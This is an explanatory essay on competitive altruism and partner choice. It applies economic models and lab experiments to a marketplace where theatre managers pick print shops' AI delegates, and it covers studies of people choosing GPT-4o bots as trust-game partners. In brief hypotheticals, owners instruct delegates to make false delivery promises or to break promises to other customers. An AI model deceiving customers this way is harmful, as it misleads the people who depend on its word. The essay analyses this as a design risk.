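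The theatre manager faces a similar decision about a shop that delivers late. Suppose a good order is worth 3 to her and a late one is worth nothing, finding a new shop costs her 2, and 40 percent of the shops she could find are honest. A new shop is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per order on average, so she should switch only if she has at least two orders left this season. If only 10 percent of shops are honest, a new shop is worth 0.3 per order, and she needs at least seven orders left to justify the search.

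The shops she could find may also be worse than the average shop. In McNamara's model, only individuals without a partner are available, and many of them are available because a partner left them. Akcay (2018), in *A nice twist on partner choice theory*, explains that this makes holding out for a better partner less attractive. If a town has 60 honest and 40 dishonest print shops, and 50 of the honest shops and 10 of the dishonest ones are fully booked, then only 10 of the 40 shops with free capacity are honest, compared with 60 of all 100. This problem is smaller where a good seller can take on any number of customers. A shop's delegate can negotiate with hundreds of theatres at once, but the shop's press still limits how many programmes it can print.

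McNamara and colleagues found that the final level of cooperation depends critically on how much individuals differ, and that mutation is one source of these differences. If all partners behave the same way, effort spent finding another one is wasted. The worked example doesn't need this variation, because the manager loses nothing by choosing and the two shops compete even though they are identical.

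The models also differ in how generosity changes. In the worked example, a delegate picks its gift to suit the competition, much like a delegate that can adjust its offers from one customer to the next. Individuals in McNamara's model never change, and generosity rises because the more generous leave more offspring. That is closer to a market in which owners replace one version of a delegate with another.

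Search costs may have to be quite high before they stop this process. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports simulations of a related model in which individuals choose partners by reputation. When each rejection halved an individual's chance of interacting, cooperation was still about 80 percent, and 43 percent of individuals were choosy. When each rejection cut the chance by 90 percent, the figures were 72 and 37 percent. But the simulated individuals knew the reputation of everyone in their group, whereas a theatre manager might know very little about the next print shop.

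### What a larger market does to generosity

In 2011, the psychologist Pat Barclay proposed a model of competition to be chosen in which the competitors are also the choosers. Everyone in a market of N individuals gives help and divides their attention among the others, who need it to claim that help. The more someone gives, the more attention and help they get in return. Barclay concluded that helping increases with the size of the market.

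In *Runaway Competition*, Wild and Cojocaru (2016) reworked the mathematics and found that the increase levels off. In the model, an individual that gives h units of help and receives r units has a payoff of mr/(mx + r) − h. Here m is the most that help can be worth to it, and x sets how quickly extra help loses its value. If m = 20 and x = 0.5, receiving 10 units of help is worth 10, but receiving 20 is worth only 13.3.

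Suppose each individual receives help in proportion to what it gives and adjusts its giving independently. With these values, the formula implies that each will give about 2.2 in a market of five, 3.3 in a market of ten and 4.1 in a market of 200. In a small market, an individual that doubles its gift also adds noticeably to the total, so its share less than doubles. This effect fades as the market grows, so giving rises, but never above about 4.14. Wild and Cojocaru found that market size stops mattering at about 200 individuals.

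Each gift grows with the market in Barclay's model because every newcomer brings more help to compete for. It shrinks in the worked example, where the manager has one contract to award however many shops compete for it. A marketplace that attracts customers as well as print shops may be closer to Barclay's model than one that attracts only shops.

In the model, competition can also go too far. A parameter z measures how strongly attention favours the generous. At z = 0 everyone receives the same, and at z = 1 help received is proportional to help given. At z = 2, someone who gives twice as much as another gets four times the share. Wild and Cojocaru derived their formula for a large market split into two halves, each of which changes its giving as a block. This could happen among delegates if two software companies each controlled half of them. With m = 20 and x = 0.5, the formula gives the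 following results.

| Strength of the preference for generous partners (z) | Help each gives | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 14.5 | −2.7 |

At z = 1, competition produces the level of giving that is best for everyone. Above that, candidates give more and are worse off. If candidates adjusted one at a time instead of in two blocks, they would already give away the whole benefit at z = 2. Wild and Cojocaru mention the potlatch, a gift-giving feast of First Nations on the Northwest Coast of North America, as a case of competitive altruism that sometimes ended in economic collapse.

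The negative payoffs depend on candidates changing their gifts only in small steps, as they do in the simulations. Somebody losing 2.7 would do better to give nothing, but giving slightly less would lose them more in help than it saved, so they keep giving the same amount. An owner, by contrast, can withdraw a delegate from the competition. In the worked example, where delegates can choose any gift, neither shop does worse on average than it would by giving nothing.

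When z was above 1 and the two halves of the simulated population started with very different levels of giving, one half dropped out of the competition and stopped helping altogether. As z rose, fewer kept competing, but those who did gave more.

Barclay and his critics also disagree about how generosity starts. Wild and Cojocaru show that a single helper in a population of non-helpers only loses, because nobody else is giving help that it could attract, so at least two must start at the same time. The problem disappears if everyone already provides a little help without losing anything by it, as a print shop might by keeping its paper samples on display, because there is then something to compete for. In simulations where attention strongly favoured the generous, even small amounts of this help drew everyone into the competition, though they lost by taking part if the amount was very small.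 If the theatre has a contract to award, the first generous print shop in town does not face Barclay's starting problem, because the contract doesn't depend on what other shops give.

### Why generosity need not run away

Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019), in *Why cooperation is not running away*, found that the level of cooperation that partner choice should produce depends on whether an individual's standards for its partner are tied to its own behaviour.

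According to the reviews published with Akcay's commentary, an individual's payoff in the model is the amount its partner gives minus a constant times the square of the amount the individual gives. If the constant is 0.1 and both partners give 5, each gets 5 − 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, which is the best they can do together. If both give 10, each gets 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.

Suppose everyone gives 5 and finding a new partner takes no time or effort. By chance, a few individuals give 6. An individual who gives 5 can hold out for one of these partners and receive 6 while still giving 5. As these demanding individuals spread, they reject partners who give 5, so selection favours giving 6. The process repeats at 7 and 8. Geoffroy and colleagues show that, when changing partners is effortless, it continues until the cost of cooperating cancels out the benefit, here at 10, leaving everyone no better off than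 if they had never cooperated.

The outcome changes if individuals can match their standards for a partner to what they themselves give. The generous then turn down partners who give less than they do, so anyone who wants a partner who gives 6 has to give 6 as well. Each then gets 6 − 0.1 × 36 = 2.4, which is less than the 2.5 each would get if both gave 5. Individuals therefore compete to form the best partnership rather than to outbid one another. When changing partner is nearly free, cooperation settles at the level that is best for the pair.

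Akcay recommended the paper but thought that earlier versions overstated how readily fixed standards lead to runaway cooperation. The model left out death, and the risk of dying gives an individual a reason to accept a mediocre partner now instead of waiting for an ideal one. In the version he first reviewed, the pool of single partners also didn't get worse over time, as it does in McNamara's model. He argued that these two factors probably explain why McNamara and colleagues did not find runaway cooperation. Even without them, the first version reached roughly the best level of cooperation for some intermediate amounts of variation between individuals. One reviewer also asked how Geoffroy and colleagues could be sure that flexible standards, and not just noise, had produced their second result.

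The theatre manager is like a demanding individual with fixed standards, who can hold out for the most generous shop and offer nothing special in return. With p = 1 and the larger gift always winning, the two shops give away their whole expected gain, as individuals do in the first version of Geoffroy's model. To match the second version, the print shops would have to choose their customers too. A shop with a good record could turn down theatres that pay late, so a manager who wanted the best printer would have to be a good customer. When only one side chooses, a designer has no reason to expect generosity to stop at the level that is best for both sides.

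### When a gift is evidence about the giver

The two shops in the worked example are identical, so the manager learns nothing from their gifts about how either shop will behave during the season. The economist Ed Hopkins studied a market in which generosity does provide that information.

Hopkins (2014), in *Competitive Altruism, Mentalizing, and Signaling*, combined two explanations of altruism: that it comes from mentalizing, the ability to understand what others are thinking, and that it is a costly signal of good genes, which attracts mates. In the model, altruists who can mentalize have an advantage over non-altruists, and the advantage grows when they can signal what they are like. Signalling takes resources, but it is worthwhile because it leads to better matches. An earlier version of the paper, Hopkins (2010), adds that once these altruists are established, newcomers who understand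 others equally well but lack altruism cannot displace them.

A gift can separate trustworthy candidates from exploitative ones if the trustworthy gain more from being chosen. Suppose an honest shop gains 20 from the season's work, but a dishonest one makes 5 on its first order, delivers late and loses the contract. The dishonest shop will never spend more than 5 to be chosen, so the honest one never needs to either. If the manager sees both gifts and always picks the larger, the honest shop wins 87.5 percent of the time and gives only 2.5 on average. The difference in gains also limits the size of the gifts, since two honest shops that each stood to gain 20 would give 10 each on average.

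Suppose the manager must commit to one shop for a season of seven orders, whatever happens. The honest shop earns 3 on each order, or 21 in total. The dishonest one earns 5 on each, or 35, so it can afford to be more generous during the trial. The honest shop then wins only 30 percent of the time, so generosity in this market is a sign that a seller expects to make its money back by cheating.

In this case, the manager would do worse by rewarding gifts than by tossing a coin. More generally, competition over gifts favours whichever candidate gains the most from being chosen, so the designer has to find out whether that candidate is the trustworthy one.

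### What a designer has to estimate

The prize V is the difference between what an owner earns when a customer picks his shop and what he earns when she doesn't. It is smaller than the profit on the contract if he has other work for the press. If the season's programmes would bring in 30 and the shop could earn 10 from other customers in the same hours, V is 20. The designer should calculate V separately for honest and dishonest sellers, over the whole time a customer is likely to stay with each.

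A designer can estimate visibility from managers' choices. A manager who sees the difference between two shops' offers with probability p, and otherwise guesses, picks the better one with probability (1 + p)/2. Suppose the designer shows managers pairs of offers whose quality is known. If they pick the better offer 75 percent of the time, p is 0.5. If they pick it 55 percent of the time, p is 0.1, which is too low for honesty to be worthwhile in the first calculation, where p had to be more than 0.2.

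Visibility may also differ between kinds of conduct. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* suggests why this matters even if most of a delegate's conduct is visible. When individuals switch partners more often, their relationships are shorter, and each has less of a stake in how the other fares. A print shop might then compete on delivery times, which every customer notices, while using cheaper ink that fades after the season ends. A single average for p would miss such a decline in unobserved conduct.

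The cost of giving is easiest to measure for honesty, where it is the extra profit a delegate could have made by lying. For other kinds of generosity, the cost to the owner and the value to the customer can differ widely. For example, checking proofs on a quiet afternoon might cost the shop 1 and save the manager 3. The formulas above use the cost to the shop because that cost limits how much the shop will give.

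Searching for a partner can take time as well as money. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, a model of how partners divide resources, the downside of being choosy depends only on how long it takes to find a new partner compared with how long a partnership lasts. A theatre that needs two weeks to find a printer and usually stays with one for two years can be picky. It has less reason to be picky if it needs a new printer for every show, because two weeks is then long compared with the time it spends working with each one. In *How choosy should I be?*, a model of mate choice, the best level of choosiness depends on how often an individual meets potential mates, how long it lives, how long mating makes it unavailable to other mates, and how much mates vary in quality.

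Competition can itself change this last quantity, the variation among candidates. Suppose a manager is comparing two shops for a season of seven orders, each worth 3 to her if the shop is honest and nothing if it isn't. If a share q of all shops is honest, checking both instead of picking at random raises her chance of getting an honest one by q(1 − q). Checking is therefore worth 0.25 × 21, or about 5.3, when half of shops are honest, and about 1 when 95 percent are. If checking costs her 2, she will check when half are honest but stop when 95 percent are, and the shops that became honest to win her business will no longer gain anything from their honesty.

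## What people do when they compete to be chosen

The calculations so far assume that candidates notice the prize of being chosen and give more to win it. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly in games played for small sums of money. The evidence is strongest where the chosen person is sure to gain something and the chooser does better with a generous partner, and much weaker where either condition is missing.

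### Being seen and being chosen

*Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007) describes an early test of competitive altruism. Two people could each donate between $0 and $10 in a cooperative game, and the experimenters doubled whatever they gave. A newcomer then joined one of the two for another game. In the first condition, the newcomer was paired at random and didn't know what either person had donated. In the second, the pairing was still random, but the newcomer knew the donations. In the third, the newcomer knew the donations and could choose a partner.

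People gave more when the newcomer could choose than in either of the other conditions, and newcomers chose the most generous people more often. The donations came before the choice, so the increase must have come from people raising their donations (escalation), not from newcomers choosing people who were already generous (sorting).

*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) describes the doubled money in the game as being split equally between the two players. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the experiment. A person who gave $1 would get $1 back, so generosity would cost nothing, but Barclay and Willer treat it as a costly signal.

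The second condition matters because people have several reasons to behave better when someone is watching. They may not want to look mean, or they may expect the newcomer to treat them well in return. Neither reason requires them to give more than the other player, because a coin toss decides who gets the partner. Being the more generous of the two helps only in the third condition. In the theatre example's terms, visibility (p) rises between the first and second conditions, but candidates can influence who wins the prize (V) only in the third.

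A marketplace for print shops could reproduce all three arrangements. It could assign orders at random and keep delivery records private, publish the records but still assign orders at random, or let theatre managers read the records and pick a shop. If delegates became equally honest under the second and third arrangements, the designer would have no evidence that competition to be chosen made them more honest than publishing the records alone.

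In 2010, Roberts and Sylwester also found that candidates gave more when others could choose them than when others only observed them. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, people learned about one another partly through gossip, and cooperation also rose with the chance of being selected.

Candidates may need to understand the situation before they compete. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues describe a study in which Herrmann and colleagues used a design like Barclay and Willer's with children. Eight-year-olds shared more when they knew that somebody might pick them to play again, but five-year-olds did not. Selection can work without this understanding, as it did in the arithmetic market, but it then takes generations of replacement rather than happening at once.

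### Why a generous gift may persuade less

Barclay also found that people were more sceptical of generosity when a dishonest giver had more to gain from a good reputation, and some people evidently faked generosity when they could.

An invented example shows how this could happen without making generosity useless as a guide. Of 100 people, 50 are reliable partners who always give $8. When the other 50 are observed but not competing to be chosen, 5 of them also give $8, so 50 of the 55 people who give that amount are reliable, or 91 percent. When a newcomer can choose between candidates, 30 of the unreliable people give $8 to improve their chances, so 50 of the 80 people who give that amount are reliable, or 62.5 percent. An $8 gift is then weaker evidence of reliability, but the newcomer should still prefer someone who gave $8, because everyone who didn't is unreliable.

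The theatre manager has the same problem when every print shop in town starts offering free proofs. She may be right to choose a shop that offers them but need to keep checking its delivery dates.

The experiments also measured only the generosity that choosers could see. The model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* predicts that unobserved help will decline, and it suggests that partners in trouble would suffer most. When partners are easy to replace, leaving one in trouble can require less sacrifice than helping. A shop that competes hard for new customers might print on time for all of them and still drop a theatre that needs a month's credit because its grant is late. In the model, the pattern persisted when individuals could have several partners at once and when they could repair a damaged reputation.

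### What generosity cost the people who gave

Hardy and Van Vugt measured both what generous people lost and how others then regarded them. In their first study, 66 students with an average age of about 17 played in groups of three. Each started with 100 pence and decided how much to put into a group fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally, so each penny contributed returned two thirds of a penny to every member of the group, including the contributor. Each student would end up with 200 pence if everyone contributed everything, but only 100 if no one contributed.

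Students in half the groups then saw what each member had contributed, while the other groups got no feedback. All the students rated one another's standing, named the person they would want as leader and played a second round.

The highest contributors earned 146 pence on average, compared with 166 for the other members of their groups. The highest contributor received 82 percent of the choices for leader in groups with feedback and 36 percent in groups without it, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Contributions rose only in the groups with feedback, where they averaged 68 pence in the second round, compared with 57 in the groups without.

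Hardy and Van Vugt attribute the rise to students knowing that others could see their contributions, but the feedback also showed them what the others had given. A student who had given 40 pence and found that the others had given 80 might have raised her contribution out of fairness rather than concern for her standing. The study also had no condition in which students saw the contributions but could not name a leader, so it cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of being watched.

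The payment rule may have discouraged generosity. The experimenters paid only the ten highest earners, so students who gave money away reduced their chance of being paid. The students still contributed more than half of their money, which suggests that they either cared about something besides the payment or did not take their small chance of winning it very seriously.

In the second study, 150 students in groups of three took money from a shared pot of 500 pence. They kept what they took unless the group's total exceeded 500, in which case nobody got anything. The experimenters told them that two people would then play another game for money and asked each student to rate the others as partners. On a scale from 1 to 7, the student who had taken least scored 5.8 on average, the middle one 4.9 and the one who had taken most 3.2.

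The students who took the least earned 147 pence, and the others earned 208. Even if their restraint guaranteed that someone would pick them, they would have made up the difference only if a partnership in the next game was worth at least 60 pence more to them than being passed over. The experiment ended before that game took place, and Hardy and Van Vugt acknowledge that they do not know whether the generous students would have recovered what they gave up.

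Students took 126 pence in the second round, down from 142 in the first. Reputation is one explanation. Another is that some groups went over 500 pence and got nothing, which would give even a selfish student a reason to take less next time.

In *Cooperators benefit through reputation-based partner choice in economic games*, Sylwester and Roberts let the people who were chosen play another game, and concluded that cooperators benefit. That result depends on how valuable the next game is. In their study, as in Barclay and Willer's, the experimenters gave the chosen person new money to start it.

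Hardy and Van Vugt's third study bears on whether people stay generous once they have won. The experimenters randomly made some of the 57 students group leaders. Leaders contributed in 81 percent of decisions and ordinary members in 65 percent, and the gap was clearest in the last rounds. Leaders seemed to contribute more partly because they felt more important. However, these students had not competed for the position, so the study provides little evidence about people who were generous only in order to get it. The owner of a print shop also cannot assume that his delegate will become more scrupulous after winning the season's contract.

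### When the prize is uncertain

People can also try to look trustworthy by punishing those who behave badly. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Barclay (2005) found that people tended to trust others who paid to punish free riders, who benefit from a group's cooperation without contributing to it. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, which Barclay wrote with Batistoni and Raihani, compared punishment with helping under the same three conditions as Barclay's experiment with Willer.

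The study had 2,253 participants, recruited online. One person divided 50 cents with a stranger, either evenly or by keeping 45. A candidate had a separate 50 cents and could spend up to 45 of them responding to an unfair division. Some candidates could only fine the unfair person, and others could only compensate the stranger, by one cent for each cent they spent.

The experimenters then paired the candidates, and either a random draw or a bystander selected one from each pair. The bystander had 30 cents and could send any amount of it to the selected candidate. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the candidate decided how much to return.

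Candidates spent about 5 cents more than anonymous candidates when a bystander would only observe them, and about 8 cents more when a bystander could choose them. The 3-cent difference between these two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The study therefore found a clear effect of being seen but no clear additional effect of competing to be chosen, for either helping or punishment.

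This is not strong evidence that competition had no effect, because an estimate of 3 cents with that p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1.5 to 7.5 cents. The true effect of choice could have been zero or as large as the effect of being observed.

Bystanders gave candidates a reason to compete. When two candidates had spent different amounts on helping, bystanders chose the more generous one 63 times out of 65. When the candidates had spent on punishing instead, bystanders chose the one who had spent more 36 times out of 56.

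| | Helping | Punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who spent nothing | 28.5% | 57.6% |
| Average amount spent | 16 cents | 9 cents |
| Bystanders who chose the candidate who had spent more | 97% | 64% |
| Estimated gain from spending more than the rival | 34 cents | 10 cents |

The last row is a rough calculation of what was at stake. Bystanders sent 18 cents on average, which became 54 after tripling. The chosen candidate returned about a third of that and kept the rest, while the other candidate got nothing from this stage, so V was about 36 cents. A candidate who spent more on helping than the rival had a 97 percent chance of being chosen instead of a 3 percent chance, which is worth 0.94 × 36, or about 34 cents. For punishment, the chance rose only from 36 to 64 percent, which is worth about 10 cents.

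Bystanders had good reason to prefer helpers. They needed one third of the tripled money back to break even, and the average candidate returned 33.4 percent. Candidates who had spent more on helping or punishing returned more, so bystanders could profit by choosing well. Candidates who spent nothing on helping were less trustworthy than those who spent nothing on punishing, which may be why bystanders relied more on helping.

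The paper suggests that the nature of the prize kept the candidates from competing harder. In Barclay and Willer's experiment and in Sylwester and Roberts's, the chosen person received new money for the next game. In this study, the chosen candidate depended on a bystander who could choose to send nothing. The paper adds that the gain may have been too small to interest people who planned to return half of what they received.

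The size of the prize does not seem enough to explain the result. A candidate who returned half of 54 cents would still keep 27, so the 94-percentage-point increase in the chance of being chosen would be worth about 25 cents, more than the average candidate spent on helping. The result is even more surprising given the previous section's formula. If the larger gift always wins and V is 36 cents, two self-interested candidates should each give 18 cents on average when a bystander can choose between them. They should give much less when chance decides, because a gift can then affect only how much the bystander sends. The experiment found a difference of 3 cents.

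Uncertainty about the prize remains a possible explanation. Candidates made a single decision without having seen what bystanders usually send, and some may have expected much less than 18 cents. Candidates respond to the prize they expect, which could be well below the average that the results imply. Confusion seems a less likely cause. Almost a third of candidates got at least one question about the incentives wrong, but excluding them did not substantially change the findings.

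Other evidence suggests that people sometimes compete without a guaranteed payment. The students in Hardy and Van Vugt's first study gained no money by being named leader. Raihani and Smith, in research on online fundraising that Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues summarise, found that men were more likely to donate to an attractive woman's appeal after other men had done so, even though they had no assurance of getting anything back. There was no such pattern when the fundraiser was a man or a less attractive woman. People may value status or attention enough to compete for it, but an owner who judges his delegate by its earnings will count neither as part of V.

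The experiments also differ in other ways that could matter. People could give up to $10 in one and spend up to 45 cents in the other. A direct test would vary only the prize. Some candidates would compete for a fixed 36 cents and others for whatever a bystander chose to send, which would also average 36 cents. If only the first group gave more, the explanation would be right.

For a print shop, a signed contract for the season is like the fixed prize, while a place on the theatre's list of approved printers is more like the bystander's payment, because the theatre may never order anything. If a contract is worth 20 and four in ten approved printers eventually get one, a place on the list is worth 8 on average. A designer who wants delegates to compete for such places could publish how many orders approved printers have received, so that owners do not have to guess what a place is worth.

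The results can also be used to check for the scepticism that Barclay and Willer observed. If bystanders distrusted gifts made to win their favour, an extra cent of spending should have earned less trust when bystanders could choose than when they could not. The estimate was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When choosers gain from a selfish partner

In all of these experiments, choosers had reason to expect more from a generous partner. Kawaguchi and Kawamura (2024), in *Partner Choice does not Promote Altruism in a Joint Taking Game*, designed a game in which choosers could expect to gain by picking a selfish partner. Their preregistered online experiment had 221 participants. Players showed no tendency towards either altruistic or selfish choices, and choosers were no more likely to pick altruistic players than selfish ones.

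Kawaguchi and Kawamura conclude that competitive altruism requires choosers to gain from choosing altruists. They found no effect among 221 people, which is consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it. If choosers cared only about their own gain, they should have preferred the selfish players, but they did not. Some may have disliked selfishness enough to give up the money, or may not have worked out which player would bring them more.

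Other evidence suggests that people care about a partner's fairness as well as the partner's resources. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016) examines how people chose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared it. When two partners were equally fair, people usually preferred the richer one. But they chose a poor, fair partner over a rich, stingy one, especially when the partners' wealth was likely to change. The fair partner can be the more profitable choice, since half of 10 is more than a tenth of 30, and the advantage grows if the fair partner becomes rich and the stingy one becomes poor.

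The theatre manager could easily be in the same position as Kawaguchi and Kawamura's observers. Suppose one print shop's press is fully booked, and its delegate offers to print her programmes by Friday by delaying another theatre's order, which it has already promised for the same day. She would get her programmes on time from a delegate that breaks its promises. If she and other managers accept such offers, competition to be chosen will favour delegates that serve their current customer by breaking promises to others. She might refuse on principle, or because she realises her own order could be delayed next.

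Owners are in this position more often, because a delegate that deceives customers may earn its owner more. The experiments that found competitive altruism are better evidence about managers choosing between shops than about owners choosing between delegates.

### Bidding for a deal

Candidates can also compete by offering a better share of the deal. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to divide something and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues cite work by Roth and colleagues in which several proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only one. The proposers quickly raised their offers.

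The same researchers tried a version with chimpanzees. Two proposers could each send up to eight grapes to a responder, who could accept one offer. A proposer whose offer was accepted kept the grapes it had not sent. In a control condition, only one proposer at a time could make an offer.

Competition did not raise offers overall, although the researchers had predicted it would. By the ninth session, chimpanzees offered about 2.5 grapes when they had a rival and 3 when they did not. But they were more likely to raise their offers within a session when they had a rival. The estimated probability that a chimpanzee's last offer would be higher than its first was 57 percent with a rival and 37 percent without one.

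Some of that difference may be due to the first offers, which averaged 2.3 grapes with a rival and 3.5 without, so the competing chimpanzees had more room to go up. They were also more likely to raise an offer after a rejection than after an acceptance, which they could do without paying attention to the rival.

The best evidence of competition comes from trials in which one proposer could see the other's offer before making its own. By the last session, chimpanzees whose previous offer had failed were outbidding offers of up to four grapes more often than their general preference for small offers would predict. They rarely outbid offers of five or more, which would have left them with two grapes at most. But the responder got its grapes immediately and did not have to judge how a proposer would behave later. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues accept that the task could be seen as bargaining, which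 makes it closer to competing on price than to competing to prove reliability.

Competition can also favour either side. *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (Debove, André and Baumard, 2015) notes that when there was competition to be chosen, people dividing money became overly generous in some experiments and overly selfish in others. One likely reason is that bargaining power depends on who has alternatives. Two print shops that want one theatre's business may offer it very good terms. If ten theatres need programmes and only one print shop is available, the shop's delegate can demand a high price and promise little.

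## Deciding what counterparts can see

Competition can make delegates more trustworthy only if choosers can see some sign of trustworthiness. A marketplace could show the theatre manager what type of delegate a print shop uses, how that delegate has behaved, or which rules bind it. The type might be as broad as "AI" or as narrow as the name of a language model, and it helps her only if delegates of the same type behave alike. A record of past orders describes this particular shop, but it helps only if the shop keeps behaving the same way. A binding rule applies to her own order, but it helps only if she understands it and the delegate cannot get around it.

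### Choosing between people and unlabelled bots

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, tested how people choose partners when some candidates are AI. Their three studies had 975 participants from Britain and the United States, who played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the ten candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

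In each round, the experimenters gave a selector 10 points and matched her with two candidates. She could send them a question, such as how many points they would return, and read their replies. She then either invested all 10 points in one of them or kept the points. If she invested, the experimenters tripled the points to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return, so a selector who got 10 back broke even. The other candidate earned nothing. The same three players never met twice, and selectors could not see how a candidate had treated anyone else.

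The experimenters gave the bots invented personalities and the rules, but no advice on how to play. Each bot had no access to rival candidates' messages and no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not respond to competition.

In the first study, the experimenters did not tell participants that there might be bots. Bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for humans. The bots also varied less and kept their promises more reliably. Yet selectors chose bots 41 percent of the time and humans 45 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

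Selectors could have easily spotted the bots by the length of their messages, which averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for humans. A selector who always picked the candidate with the longer reply would have found the most profitable partner in 76 percent of rounds. The real selectors did so in 63 percent, even in the second half of the game. They still earned more than selectors in all-human groups because they often ended up with a bot.

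### How bots' generosity improved the reputation of humans

After each decision, Jiang and colleagues asked selectors how much they expected each candidate to return. In all-human groups, these estimates were about right. In mixed groups, selectors expected 12.8 points from humans, which was 1.4 too many, and 13.7 from bots, which was 5.4 too few. They had attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots.

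The researchers fitted a simple learning model to these estimates, in which a selector moves her expectation part of the way towards what she has just received. If she expects 13 points, receives 19 and moves a fifth of the way, her new expectation is 13 + 0.2 × (19 − 13) = 14.2. If the return came from a bot, a selector who can tell the two types apart changes only her expectation of bots. In the unlabelled groups, a return from one type also changed what selectors expected from the other.

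An earlier version of the work, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, gives selectors' estimates at the start and end of the first study. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from humans, who returned 12.9. By the last round, they expected 13.7 but humans returned only 9.7, so their estimates had become less accurate with experience. The paper also tested whether selectors simply disliked the bots. When selectors expected the same return from two unlabelled candidates, they showed no preference for the human.

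The selectors' estimates show the effect Akerlof described, in which good sellers share the reward for their quality with all other sellers. A theatre manager who cannot tell delegates apart will give the honest ones too little credit and the dishonest ones too much, no matter how many orders she places.

### What labels changed

In the second study, the experimenters told everyone that some candidates could be bots. In half the groups, they also marked each candidate as human or bot. The third study repeated the second with 18 rounds instead of 10. In the table, the share of rounds in which selectors kept their points is 100% minus the other two shares.

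| Groups and rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a human | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, unlabelled, all rounds | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Second study, labelled, first two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second study, labelled, second half | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Third study, unlabelled, second half | 50% | 41% | 9% |

With labels, selectors avoided bots at first, although they expected at least as much from bots as from humans. They learned quickly, and by the last round of the second study they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. They also learned to believe the bots' promises and to discount the humans'. On average, their choices earned 2.7 points less than the best available choice, compared with 3.9 less in the unlabelled groups.

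In the third study's longer games, selectors without labels also came to choose bots more often than humans. But as they chose humans less often, they mostly kept their points instead, whereas selectors with labels switched to bots. Those whose estimates were least accurate kept their points most often. Keeping points could be a first step towards unraveling, because selectors who stop investing turn away trustworthy candidates along with the rest. The withdrawal was small, though, as selectors in the unlabelled groups still invested in about nine out of ten rounds in the second half.

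### Why nobody tried to outbid the bots

In the labelled groups of the second study, humans returned less in later rounds, whereas competitive altruism would predict that they returned more once selectors began to prefer bots. They made up for being chosen less often by keeping more of each investment. For example, a candidate who returns 12 of the 30 points and is chosen half the time earns an average of 0.5 × 18 = 9 per round. If he returns 10 and is chosen only 45 percent of the time, he still earns 0.45 × 20 = 9. Over 18 rounds this approach stopped working, and humans earned significantly less in the second half. Even then, selectors invested in a human about 40 percent of the time, so the pressure on humans to improve was limited.

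Jiang and colleagues suggest that the lack of individual reputations also discouraged competition. A human who returned 5 points more would have raised the average of the group's five human candidates by only 1 point. All five would have shared any extra investment, but only he would have given up the points. The label showed selectors his type but not his own past conduct, and p in the earlier calculations was the chance that they would see that conduct. The bots could not adapt either, so the generous candidates' growing share of the investments came from sorting, without any escalation.

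Labelling delegates by model would create the same problem for print shops. Suppose ten shops use a model known for honesty, but one owner has told it to promise everyone Friday. If an order placed with an honest shop is worth 3 to the manager and one placed with a dishonest shop is worth nothing, she expects 2.7 from each of the ten. The dishonest shop therefore gets as many orders as each of the other nine.

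A label can encourage competition if one company controls the behavior of every delegate that carries it. If a software company wrote the instructions for all ten delegates and owners could not change them, the company would receive the full benefit of a better reputation and the full loss from a worse one, just as a single candidate with its own record would. A designer who wants to use model names as labels should therefore first find out how much owners can change a delegate's honesty.

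### Whether the preference for AI would last

GPT-4o was generous in these games by default. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to several other language models, and all but one small model from Mistral returned more points than humans did. An owner's instructions could change this. In *CoopEval*'s basic games, for example, most models nearly always defected when told to maximise their own points. If people met delegates with such instructions, they could learn by the same process to avoid anything labelled AI.

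Earlier research is less favourable to labels. Jiang and colleagues write that people sometimes cooperate less once they know an agent is AI, citing several studies, including Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues' *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. They also point out that much of this work looked at single encounters, which give people no chance to learn. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on a study in which AI made decisions on people's behalf, as a delegate does. Their partners showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew AI was involved, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

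A marketplace that introduces labels should therefore expect honest AI delegates to lose orders at first. How quickly they recover depends on how often customers buy. A theatre that orders programmes twice a year would need five years to complete the second study's ten rounds. The designer could shorten this by publishing how often each type of delegate's orders arrived late across the marketplace, so that managers could learn from other people's orders. In the EU, the designer may have no choice about using labels, because the AI Act requires disclosure of AI involvement.

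AI choosers can also be prejudiced. In *Social Priors* (2026), language models decided how much money to send to a partner in a trust game. Different training had left some models with a favourable view of people who use AI assistants and others with an unfavourable one. After ten exchanges in which the partner had paid them back fairly, the models with the unfavourable view sent $7.3 to someone described only as a person but $3.7 to an AI-assistant user with the same history. The models with the favourable view sent about $8.6 in both cases.

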